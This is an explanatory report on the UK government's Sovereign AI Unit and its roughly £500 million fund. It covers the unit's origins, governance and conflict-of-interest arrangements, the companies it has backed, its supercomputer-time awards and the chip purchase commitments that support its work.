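# The UK Sovereign AI Unit and its £500 million fund

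## What is the Sovereign AI Unit, and where did it come from?

The Sovereign AI Unit is a British government body that invests public money in UK artificial intelligence companies. It also gives them time on state-funded supercomputers, help with visas and a way into government contracts. Its investing arm is called the Sovereign AI Fund, and official pages often just say "Sovereign AI". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set the unit up in 2025, and it opened as a fund in April 2026 with about £500 million. Ministers hope it will give the UK sovereign capability, meaning the ability to build, run or control a technology without depending on the goodwill of foreign firms or states.

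The fund's aim is narrower than its name suggests. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in June that it does not seek total self-sufficiency (*Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* describes a "sovereign edge" in fields where Britain is already strong, rather than a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. The October 2026 Budget added money, but the official figures differ. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives £60 million, while the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), published a month later, gives £140 million.

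### From BritGPT to a safety institute

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT told a House of Commons committee that Britain needed national investment in large language models, the technology behind the chatbot. He warned that without it, Britain risked losing out to the big technology companies and perhaps to China. The idea of a home-grown model soon got the nickname BritGPT.

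Rishi Sunak's government responded that April with £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many uses. Ministers gave the taskforce the job of building British capability in these models and making sure people could use them safely. They cited the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic as the example to follow.

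Within months, safety work had displaced the body's other job. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth as chair. He was an investor who had just published an essay in the Financial Times urging developers to slow the race towards what he called God-like AI. By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to study the dangers of the most capable models. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

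The institute tests frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, for dangerous capabilities. In March 2024 the chancellor credited it with being the first government body to evaluate such models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. It has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. It tested models that others had built, mostly in California. Work on public supercomputers continued separately, but no part of government was responsible for backing British companies that might build their own AI.

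### Clifford's fiftieth recommendation

Matt Clifford returned to the question in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in very young companies, and had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. The last of his 50 recommendations was to create a unit, "UK Sovereign AI", with the power to partner with private companies and a mandate to maximise the UK's stake in frontier AI.

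The unit's purpose, as Clifford put it, was to make Britain an AI maker and not just an AI taker. A country that only buys AI from abroad may still become more productive, but it earns little of the profit and has little say in how the technology develops. Clifford therefore wanted "national champions", British companies that lead the world in some important part of the industry. He proposed that the unit support them through investment and joint ventures, and with things that only a state can offer, such as public data, computing power and close work with the national security agencies. Keir Starmer's government said it would take forward all 50 recommendations.

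The government has since been fairly plain that this was not a plan for BritGPT. When an MP asked in January 2026 about the merits of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab", Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that US companies currently provide most frontier capability. He wrote that the government's approach is to make sure the UK can get access to the best models in the world while protecting its own interests. So over three years, a demand for one national model turned into a policy of buying stakes in private companies.

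### The money, the chair and the launch

Three announcements about British AI in June 2025 used the word "sovereign", but one was unrelated to the unit's budget. In that one, at London Tech Week on 9 June, the American chipmaker Nvidia launched a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, in which companies such as BAE Systems, Barclays and BT would promote AI infrastructure in Britain. Despite the similar name, the forum is an industry group, separate from the unit, which is part of the government.

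Two days later, in the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, put £2 billion into AI, with up to £500 million of it for the unit. On 23 June the government published a Digital and Technologies Sector Plan alongside its Modern Industrial Strategy, which included the new unit. A year later, the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* update presented the fund as part of the government's answer to "changing geopolitical realities".

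DSIT at first hired on ordinary civil service terms. BeBeez carried an early advertisement for a head of ventures, who would find opportunities, make the case for government involvement and carry out deals. The salary was £67,250 to £79,440, well below what venture capital firms pay dealmakers, with a 28.97 per cent pension contribution. The hire would work directly with Clifford, by then the prime minister's adviser on AI.

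The unit existed by September, but most of its money had not yet arrived. In a written answer, *Sovereign AI Unit*, Narayan (2025) said the funding would become available the following April. The unit had already put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that produces data for drug discovery, and allocated some supercomputer time.

On 20 November 2025 the UK government named the venture capitalist James Wise as chair in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. By then the sum had become "almost £500 million". It was back to "up to £500 million" in January 2026, in the UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and Narayan has since used "around". On his appointment, Wise said the fund should be the first choice of founders building essential parts of the UK's AI infrastructure and economy, and should make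 "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer".

The launch took place on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a self-driving company that grew out of research at the University of Cambridge. Liz Kendall, then the secretary of state in charge of DSIT, promised "the speed of venture" backed by the strength of the nation state (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). She also repeated Clifford's line about makers and takers, which he had written fifteen months earlier. The fund's first equity investment (money in exchange for part-ownership of a company) went to Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chip work together.

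Wise spent part of the evening answering the charge that a government fund would be slow. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026) reports that he described meeting a company's founders on a Monday, doing due diligence on the Tuesday, deciding on the Wednesday and taking the founders out to celebrate on the Thursday. This is an effective reply to the complaint about bureaucracy, but it is less comforting to anyone worried about how carefully officials check a company before they put public money into it.

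### Who runs it, and who decides

Wise is a partner at Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm, and kept that job when he took the government one, according to TechRound's *UK government launch Sovereign AI Unit*. London Tech Week's *James Wise* lists the payments company GoCardless and the AI start-up Convergence among his past investments. The American software company Salesforce has since bought Convergence. Such sales are a normal way for venture investors to make money, but they also transfer control of British AI companies abroad, so Wise's two tests for the fund will sometimes conflict.

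Suzanne Ashman, the managing partner, leads the unit day to day. She is a civil servant, not an outside adviser. The job description, Sovereign AI's *Managing Partner*, gave the holder charge of the investment strategy, oversight of every deal from first search to signature, and discretion over an operating budget of several million pounds. Kendall introduced Joséphine Kant at the launch as head of ventures, but the Sovereign AI website now lists her as investment partner, alongside Will Bushby, an investor.

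The fullest account of how decisions work is an answer that Narayan gave to an MP on 22 May 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, described four layers:

- Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for it.
- The money goes through British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company that DSIT already had. Its board delegates authority over individual investments, up to a set limit.
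- An investment committee uses that authority. Ashman chairs it, and it reports to the company's board every month.
- A Strategy Board, which also receives the committee's monthly reports, oversees the whole programme.

This is broadly what Kendall meant when she said at Wayve that the committee would choose companies "free from political interference". It also differs from the original design, as Narayan had expected in September 2025 that the investments would go through the British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that finances smaller firms. In his May answer, he did not give a figure for the delegated limit or say whether Wise has a vote on the committee. London Tech Week's profile describes Wise's role as support on strategy.

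Wise's vote matters because he is also a partner at Balderton, and may well want to invest in the same start-ups as the fund or may already own part of their competitors. The conflict-of-interest statement on the unit's website, Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), covers only Ashman. She also came from venture capital, at the London firm LocalGlobe, and is married to Euan Blair, founder of the training company Multiverse and a son of the former prime minister Tony Blair. The MP had asked in May about both her previous roles and her "personal connections".

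Narayan replied that Ashman had won the post in a three-month, five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers took no part. The reply also said that she stands aside from any decision that touches a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests, under arrangements she agreed with DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. The unit published its own statement in August, which is nearly identical to Narayan's answer. It sets out a rule but does not list any holdings, companies or people, so an outsider looking at a particular deal cannot work out whether Ashman should have stood aside.

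Clifford's UK government transparency page lists his directorships and the conditions of his appointment as adviser, including a duty to declare any private interest, his own or a close relative's, that might appear to conflict with his public duties. But Democracy for Sale reported in *Revealed* in March 2025 that he had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms, and that his public register had earlier left out several AI businesses. The number of interests probably reflects his line of work as much as anything particular to him, since Entrepreneur First takes small stakes in a great many start-ups. Anyone with enough experience to run a fund like this one is likely to have similar interests.

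### Three ministers and a missing department

Peter Kyle was the secretary of state when DSIT set the unit up. He left in the reshuffle of September 2025. An MP asked on 4 September what progress he had made with the unit, and by the time an answer came on 16 September, Kendall had replaced him and Narayan had just joined the department as a junior minister. Kendall saw the fund through to its launch.

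In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and promptly abolished DSIT. Narayan was promoted to minister of state for AI and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). He is not a full member of cabinet. His post is shared between the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, and an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

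Burnham also created a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI through public services. It too is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it, and Narayan leads it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

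Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* called the result "centralisation without consolidation". AI strategy now sits closer to the prime minister, but research funding, digital services and online safety have gone to other departments, and Narayan works beneath more senior ministers who control the spending. Dods also cited a warning from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the break-up could cost the government focus and expertise. Some technology leaders, however, welcomed having AI nearer the centre. The fund depends on procurement, visas and supercomputers, all of which other parts of government control, so a minister with a seat at cabinet could well be more useful to it than a department of its own, if Narayan can get his colleagues to act.

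It is hard to establish which department the unit moved to. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official account of the changes, lists AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI as moving to the Cabinet Office but does not mention the unit. The unit could have gone there or to the business department, which the same fact sheet makes responsible for helping innovative firms start and grow. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that, as late as 11 September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to another one. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026), which an analyst updated a week after DSIT was abolished, still places the unit in DSIT.

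The best evidence of which department now houses the unit is the heading on its press releases. The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly issued *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) on 3 August. The 23 November release announcing the fund's investment in the defence company Agon came from the Cabinet Office and Narayan, who spoke for the government in it. This suggests the unit is now in the Cabinet Office, but press releases are weak evidence of legal ownership. The fund invests through a company that belonged to DSIT, and the fact sheet does not name a new owner. Ashman's arrangements for standing aside raise a similar but smaller uncertainty, because the official who agreed them ran a department that no longer exists.

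## What does the unit give companies, and whom has it backed?

Each kind of support the unit offers has its own rules and application, although ministers present them as one package. Most companies backed so far are publicly known to have received only one kind.

### Shares on market terms

The fund invests alongside private investors on what Sovereign AI's May strategy calls "market terms". In principle, this means it pays the same share price as everyone else in the funding round. That gives officials some protection against overpaying, because others are risking their own money at the same valuation. The deals also fall outside British subsidy rules, which apply when the state offers better terms than the market would. Wise told the Anglofuturism podcast that the taxpayer takes the loss if a company fails and keeps the gains if it succeeds.

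Published sources give different limits for a single investment. Boardwave (2026), a network for European software founders, told its members in April that the cap was £20 million. The search-engine description of Sovereign AI's home page still gives a range of £1 million to £20 million, but the visible text on the page and the May strategy both give a limit of £10 million. The unit probably settled on the lower figure around the launch and didn't update the hidden description. However, the £10 million limit applies to "early-stage" investments, and the fund also backs growth-stage companies, so a £20 million limit may still apply to later rounds.

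### Supercomputer time and the right of first refusal

A company can get up to 1 million GPU hours free. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the chip developers use to train and run most AI. A million GPU hours is enough to run 1,000 chips for about six weeks.

Applicants must do substantial AI research in the UK. The unit then judges them on the four criteria in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*: relevance to British capability, a plan for growth, technical quality and a need for the computing power. It also carries out due diligence. The first round has closed.

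In return, some of the first six recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal, which lets it take up a future investment before other investors can. Free computing power can make a company much more valuable, but unlike an equity investment it gives the state no shares, so without this right the whole gain would go to the private owners. According to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the right creates a path to later funding and lets the public share in the value.

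The right is fairly weak, though, because the fund still has to pay for the shares, presumably at the market price, and so does not recover the cost of the computing. It is most useful when so many investors want shares in a company that the fund might otherwise not get any. It could also put off private investors, who may not want to spend weeks negotiating a deal that the government can then take. The government did not name the companies that agreed to it.

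### Government as an early customer

The R&D Procurement Scheme pays companies to develop technology that a public body needs. The body sets a problem, companies compete to solve it, and the winners build and test their ideas in real working conditions. Contracts run from £250,000 to £10 million, with most expected to be around £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026).

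The terms suit small firms. There is no minimum turnover or cash reserve, and a company with genuine cash-flow problems may get some of the money upfront. Companies keep the intellectual property and can sell what they build to other customers. Stotles' *Request for information Sovereign AI R&D procurement* reproduces terms the government floated in April, under which the state would keep a right to use the results. The scheme covers only research, development and testing, and a successful pilot does not guarantee a larger order.

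John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, launched the first four competitions on 31 August. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) lists them:

- NHS productivity, with the Department of Health and Social Care.
- Connecting data and frontier AI across defence systems, with the Ministry of Defence.
- More efficient public computing, with the business department and a laboratory funded by ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research.
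- Managing the risks of AI agents, with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The first two contracts came on 2 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite, a defence software company, won £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. This is quite a practical form of sovereignty, since a supplier has less power over a customer that can switch to another.

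Doubleword won £2 million to give government access to leading open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) hosted on computers in the UK. It has 18 months and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Doubleword was also one of the first six companies to get supercomputer time, and the Cabinet Office credits it with tripling this kind of efficiency in earlier work on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol. It is the best example so far of a company moving from one form of support to another.

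The scheme's size has been £80 million, £100 million and £180 million at different times. Boardwave described an £80 million procurement round in April, with contracts of up to £5 million. But the government was then only asking companies for their views, and in May the unit was still designing the scheme, according to Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026). The £80 million plan seems to have become the £100 million scheme that opened in August, so the £180 million figure probably did not come from adding the two. The December awards were the first contracts under the £100 million scheme.

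The October Budget better explains the increase. The £60 million that HM Treasury announced was for investing directly in companies. The Cabinet Office figure of £140 million is £80 million higher, and the contract scheme grew by the same amount between the September and December versions of the unit's website. So the Budget probably added £60 million for shares and £80 million for contracts, which would make both official figures correct. The government did not state this split explicitly in its announcements.

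### Grants, visas and introductions

The unit also gives grants for what it calls strategic assets, which for now means datasets and automated laboratories that many companies could use. The first round had £9 million, and individual grants could range from £1 million to the full £9 million. Sovereign AI will pay the full cost of an asset that is open to everyone and will not be exploited commercially by its creator. For a commercial project, it normally pays up to half, or up to 70 per cent in special cases, and the rest must come from private sources. The investment committee makes the final decision.

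At launch, the unit offered visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for each company receiving investment. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the costs at £3,000 to £14,000 per person, so ten visas are worth £30,000 to £140,000, which is small next to an investment of £1 million or more. For a company trying to hire a researcher who has other offers, the speed is probably worth more than the savings.

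The company pays for each visa first, and Sovereign AI reimburses it once the visa has been granted and the person has started work in a UK research job. Companies with equity investment can claim for ten hires, while those with only computing time, a grant or a contract can apply to claim for five.

The offer is vaguest on data and regulation. The unit says it will work with the National Data Library and the Health Data Research Service to find useful public data, and with the Regulatory Innovation Office to identify rules that hold companies back. It promises "engagement" with these bodies, which it does not control, but not access to a dataset or a regulator's approval.

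### How the £500 million divides

At the April launch, the government described a £282 million offer to support research and development. Boardwave treated this as separate from the £500 million. It divided the full £500 million by a £20 million cap and concluded that the fund would back roughly 25 companies.

The £282 million is more likely part of the £500 million than an addition to it. The Spending Review had allocated up to £500 million to the whole unit, and the government mentioned no extra allocation at the launch. The known programmes also come close to £282 million. Sovereign AI plans to spend up to £160 million on strategic assets over four years, subject to approval, and the original £100 million for contracts brings the total to £260 million. That leaves £22 million for visas and other support.

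On this reading, about £218 million was left for equity and everything else, and the Budget raised that to £278 million. If none of it went on running costs, £278 million would pay for 27 investments of £10 million or 13 of £20 million. If Boardwave is right, the fund has about twice as much to invest.

The unit's announcements do not give the official split between equity and other support, the amount invested in any company, or the size of the stake the unit received. It is also unclear whether supercomputer time counts against the £500 million, and how much the fund is holding back to invest again in companies it already partly owns. Venture funds normally keep a reserve for this, because an investor's share shrinks if it does not join later funding rounds.

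### The companies

By May the fund had invested in Callosum, Isomorphic Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, and the British Business Bank had also invested in Ineffable, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) reported that all three investments were for undisclosed sums. The fund invested in OLIX in July.

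The fund backed three more companies in November. Potential Sciences received money and computing time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup using AI* (2026). The British Business Bank again invested alongside the fund, this time in Fractile, as described in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Agon was the fund's first joint investment with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technology with civilian and military uses.

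| Date (2026) | Company | Activity | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Callosum | Software that lets different chips work together | Equity | UK government |
| April | Prima Mente | AI models of biology, for research on brain disease | Compute | UK government |
| April | Cosine | AI models and coding agents for defence and regulated industries | Compute | UK government |
| April | Cursive | AI agents that learn from use | Compute | UK government |
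| April | Doubleword | Cheaper running of trained AI models | Compute | UK government |
| April | Twig Bio | AI for designing microbes used in manufacturing | Compute | UK government |
| April | Odyssey | AI models that simulate the physical world | Compute | UK government |
| By May | Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Equity | Global Government Forum |
| By May | Ineffable Intelligence | New learning algorithms | Equity, with the British Business Bank | Global Government Forum |
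| July | OLIX | Chips for running AI models | Equity, in a nine-figure round | Cabinet Office |
| November | Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry, based on the laws of physics | Equity, in an eight-figure round, and compute | Cabinet Office |
| November | Fractile | AI chips | Equity, in a round of over £500 million, with the British Business Bank | Cabinet Office |
| November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | Equity, in a $70 million round, with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund | Cabinet Office |
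| December | Arondite | Software for running AI in defence | £3.1 million contract | Cabinet Office |
| December | Doubleword | Cheaper running of AI models for government | £2 million contract | Cabinet Office |

This list is missing at least one equity investment, because the Cabinet Office called OLIX the fifth company to receive equity and only three earlier ones appear above. The missing company could be Tendrils. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published on 8 December, lists Tendrils among hardware companies supported through Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, but does not specify which of the two invested.

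According to the same OLIX announcement, 11 companies had received some kind of backing. That total matches the five with equity investment plus the six that got computing time in April, so the fund had apparently not yet bought shares in any of those six, and therefore had not used a right of first refusal.

Three of the seven named equity investments are in chips or the software that coordinates them. This fits the fund's original priorities, which Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* lists as computing, new foundation models, health, scientific discovery, and trust and safety. None of the seven works mainly on trust and safety, although one of the four contract competitions covers the risks of AI agents.

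The Budget added a sixth area, Physical and Industrial AI. Physical AI generally means AI that senses and acts in the real world, for example by controlling robots or factory machines. Agon, announced less than a month later, is close to this area because it trains and tests autonomous military systems. But the unit was already interested in defence, which its grant programme had listed as a priority since April.

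### How much influence does a small stake buy?

Fractile is the clearest example of how little of a large company the fund can afford. The company raised more than £500 million in November, at a valuation of more than £5 billion. The government did not publish the fund's contribution, but suppose it was £20 million, the higher of the two published limits:

- Share of the round: £20 million ÷ £500 million = 4 per cent.
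- Share of the company: £20 million ÷ £5 billion = 0.4 per cent.

Both percentages are upper limits, because the round and the valuation were larger than the figures used here. A £10 million investment would halve them. The British Business Bank's money would increase the total public stake, but the Cabinet Office did not disclose the bank's investment either.

A 0.4 per cent shareholder has almost no formal power. British company law normally requires 5 per cent of the votes to force a general meeting and more than 25 per cent to block a major change such as rewriting the company's constitution. Investors can negotiate extra rights, such as regular financial information or a veto over certain decisions, but the government has not announced any for Fractile. To stop a foreign company from buying Fractile, ministers would have to rely on the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which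 lets them block takeovers on security grounds whether or not the state owns shares.

The fund has more bargaining power in smaller rounds. Agon's $70 million round valued the company at $450 million. An investment of £10 million, or about $13.5 million at the exchange rate Global Government Forum used in May, would have supplied almost a fifth of the money and bought about 3 per cent of the company. That is still a small stake, but an investor supplying that much of a round has a better chance of negotiating special rights.

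The unit also hopes that its backing will attract private money. Sovereign AI cites a programme at Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, in which £100 million of grants "leveraged" more than £1.25 billion of private investment. This is weak evidence, because promising companies attract both grants and investors, and some of the private money would have come anyway. The argument is weaker still for Fractile, whose other investors included the large American firms CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint. Sovereign AI supplied at most 4 per cent of the round, so it probably did not decide whether the round went ahead. The government probably has more influence over Fractile as a customer than as an investor. In December it announced more than £140 million of contracts for Fractile and two other British hardware companies, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Cabinet Office.

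### Is Isomorphic Labs a British company?

At the April launch, the UK government said that backing British companies early would reduce reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants". About a month later, one of the fund's first investments went to Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to one of those giants, Google's parent company Alphabet. Isomorphic designs drugs using AI, has its headquarters in London, and grew out of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014.

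Isomorphic easily passes the unit's test. The Cabinet Office describes backed companies as "firmly anchored in the UK" if their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff are based there. To decide which companies outside its equity portfolio can claim visa costs, Sovereign AI uses a longer list that includes where the company is legally based, where it does its main research and how much tax it is likely to pay in the UK. Neither list includes who owns the company.

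Wise has a reasonable economic defence of this approach. He told the Anglofuturism podcast that DeepMind was not simply a loss to Britain, because its staff stayed and paid tax there, and Alphabet spent billions building it up. The same could be true of Isomorphic, and the taxpayer now has a share in any profits too. But the investment does little for sovereign capability, if that means control, because a small public shareholding would be unlikely to stop Alphabet from moving Isomorphic's research to California.

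Odyssey raises a milder version of the problem, as it has British founders and a significant UK team but also operates in California. Another weakness of the test is that a foreign takeover would not necessarily change the result. If an American company bought OLIX, it would still count as anchored in the UK as long as enough of OLIX's engineers stayed.

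## Which public computers, chip purchases and datasets support the unit's work?

The Sovereign AI Unit controls its own grants for datasets and a reserved share of time on public computers, and it chooses which companies get that time. For everything else, it depends on other bodies' budgets and timetables. It does not own a supercomputer, and other parts of government run the chip purchases and most of the data programmes that ministers mention alongside it.

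### The AI Research Resource

The unit's free computing time comes from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers that British researchers, smaller companies and public bodies can use for free. The idea came from a 2023 review, The Future of Compute, which found that the country lacked machines suited to AI. The largest British systems before then had only a few hundred older GPUs each, according to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024).

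Isambard-AI, the main AIRR machine, has 5,448 GPUs, the most that its suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, could fit within the site's 5-megawatt power supply. The University of Bristol first proposed 3,000, but DSIT then asked for the largest system the site could run. The Bristol team expected to have the full machine in service by the end of 2024, but the government didn't launch it until July 2025.

That same month, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out how AIRR would grow twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", at a cost of over £1 billion. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give the same figure of 21 exaFLOPS as the peak speed of Isambard-AI alone, so in 2025 AIRR was mostly one machine.

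Much of the growth should come from a new £750 million supercomputer that combines ordinary GPUs with newer kinds of chip. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host it, schedules the first part for early 2028 and the rest for the 2029/30 financial year. In July the department was still looking for a site. This machine is separate from the national supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, which also has a budget of up to £750 million. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the main public funder of research, is paying for the Edinburgh machine, which will also do traditional scientific modelling and is not part of AIRR.

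| AIRR system | Location | What it is | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GPUs | Launched July 2025 | McIntosh-Smith and colleagues |
| Dawn | Cambridge | About 1,000 Intel GPUs | In use | McIntosh-Smith and colleagues |
| Zenith | Cambridge | Extra capacity, paid for by DSIT and UKRI | Added in 2026 | DSIT |
| AIRR Cloud | Various | Computing time from cloud providers, for up to £250 million | Planned | UK government |
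| Mixed-chip supercomputer | No site in July 2026 | £750 million system with several kinds of chip | Due in stages from early 2028 | DSIT |
| AIRR Foundry | Durham | £9.8 million machine for demonstrating British chips | Announced December 2026 | Cabinet Office |

The existing machines give Britain only partial sovereignty. The government decides who uses them, and sensitive data can stay in the country, but the main chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn come from American companies. The cloud service will add another layer of suppliers, because DSIT expects the main contractor to buy capacity from a range of commercial providers (*AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*).

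The unit shares AIRR with many other users. The roadmap divides access into general projects, large scientific "missions" and dedicated shares for the unit and for AISI, which uses its share to test AI models. The unit and AISI each decide how to use their share, while the department sets the overall access policy. Other users include Astronomical AI, a small British company that trained software on Isambard-AI to help diagnose lung cancer from CT scans.

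### What a million GPU hours buys

By June 2026, the unit had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Applications averaged about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum award. The unit responded by doubling the AIRR time available to its companies, but the announcement did not give the number of hours before or after.

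The size of Isambard-AI helps to put these figures in proportion:

- One maximum award: 1,000,000 hours ÷ 5,448 GPUs = 184 hours, or the whole machine for just under eight days.
- The same award over a year: 1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = 114 GPUs running continuously.
- The machine's yearly total: 5,448 × 8,760 = about 48 million GPU hours, with no time lost to repairs.

So the applicants asked for about 40 per cent more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year if it had no other users. If each of the first six recipients got the full million hours, the unit met 9 per cent of this demand. But the computing is free, so companies have an incentive to ask for more than they would pay for. The 67 million hours requested are a sign that the offer is popular, but a poor guide to how much computing British start-ups need.

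An award is also fairly cheap for the government. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of building and running Isambard-AI at over £300 million across five or six years. If the machine were always busy, that would be a little over £1 per GPU hour, or just over £1 million for a maximum award. The fund's limit for a single early-stage equity investment is about ten times the cost of that award.

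How far an award goes depends on the model a company wants to build. Each GPU in Isambard-AI has a peak speed of almost 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but that figure assumes low-precision numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. Developers usually train with more precise numbers, and the chips spend some of their time waiting for data. A realistic rate is about a tenth of the peak, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second:

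1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This would be enough to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, more than four times, but it is far too little for a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is about 350 times the maximum award, and would take all of Isambard-AI more than seven years. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and companies rarely publish these figures, so the largest runs are probably bigger by now.

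The awards make more sense for specialised models in fields such as biology, or for adapting a model that someone else has trained. The planned expansion of AIRR would do little to change this. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow roughly 3,000-fold over five years, compared with twentyfold for AIRR. The trend may well slow as training runs get more expensive, but it would have to slow a great deal for AIRR to keep up.

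### AI Growth Zones

AI Growth Zones are sites where the government eases planning and access to electricity to help companies build large data centres. Private investors pay for most of the construction. By January 2026 there were five, in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire, and the government credited them with £28.2 billion of investment. Each zone also gets £5 million of public money to help local firms and workers use AI.

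The zones are planned to be much larger than AIRR. DSIT wants each of the main sites to be able to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, 100 times Isambard-AI's power limit. Some of the investment was uncertain when ministers announced it. In November 2025 the government said that the South Wales zone would bring £10 billion of investment, but added in a note at the end of the press release that work was under way to find an investor. The trade association techUK also pointed out that the zone did not yet have a firm investor.

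The unit has no authority over the zones and no reserved computing time in them. The zones matter to the unit mainly as a possible market for British chips. DSIT plans for British companies to prove their chips in AIRR and then sell them to the much larger data centres in the zones. The companies running those data centres will presumably choose whichever chips suit them best, and most will already have an established supplier.

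### Buying chips before they are ready

A company with a new kind of chip has difficulty finding its first customer. It must pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before anyone can test the chip in a working data centre, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). Investors are reluctant to cover those costs without evidence of demand. The first buyer also takes most of the risk that the chip won't work, while later buyers benefit from seeing how it performs, so each customer has a reason to let someone else go first.

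The government's answer is an advance market commitment, a promise made before a product is ready to buy it if it meets a set standard. In the best-known earlier example, a group of donors that included the UK pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 towards vaccines against pneumococcal disease, giving manufacturers a reason to expand production for poor countries.

Under an advance market commitment, the state gets working hardware and the company gets a future sale if it can make the chip work. The company can show this commitment to investors when it needs money to finish the chip. A grant, by contrast, pays for research even if no usable product comes of it. An equity investment gives the company money immediately, and the state profits only if its shares rise in value.

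The government's commitment to buy chips began in November 2025 at up to £100 million. Narayan (2025), in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, told a House of Lords committee that the government would buy the chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. The following June, the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million and added a later purchase of specialised hardware worth £250 million. Hardware from both purchases will go into the new AIRR supercomputer. The remaining £350 million of the supercomputer's budget is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related costs.

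Ministers described the plan as worth over £1.1 billion, and its main public commitments add up to about that much: £750 million for the supercomputer, up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a private hardware fund, £120 million for innovation, £80 million for skills and £18 million for security research. The supercomputer makes up about two-thirds of the total.

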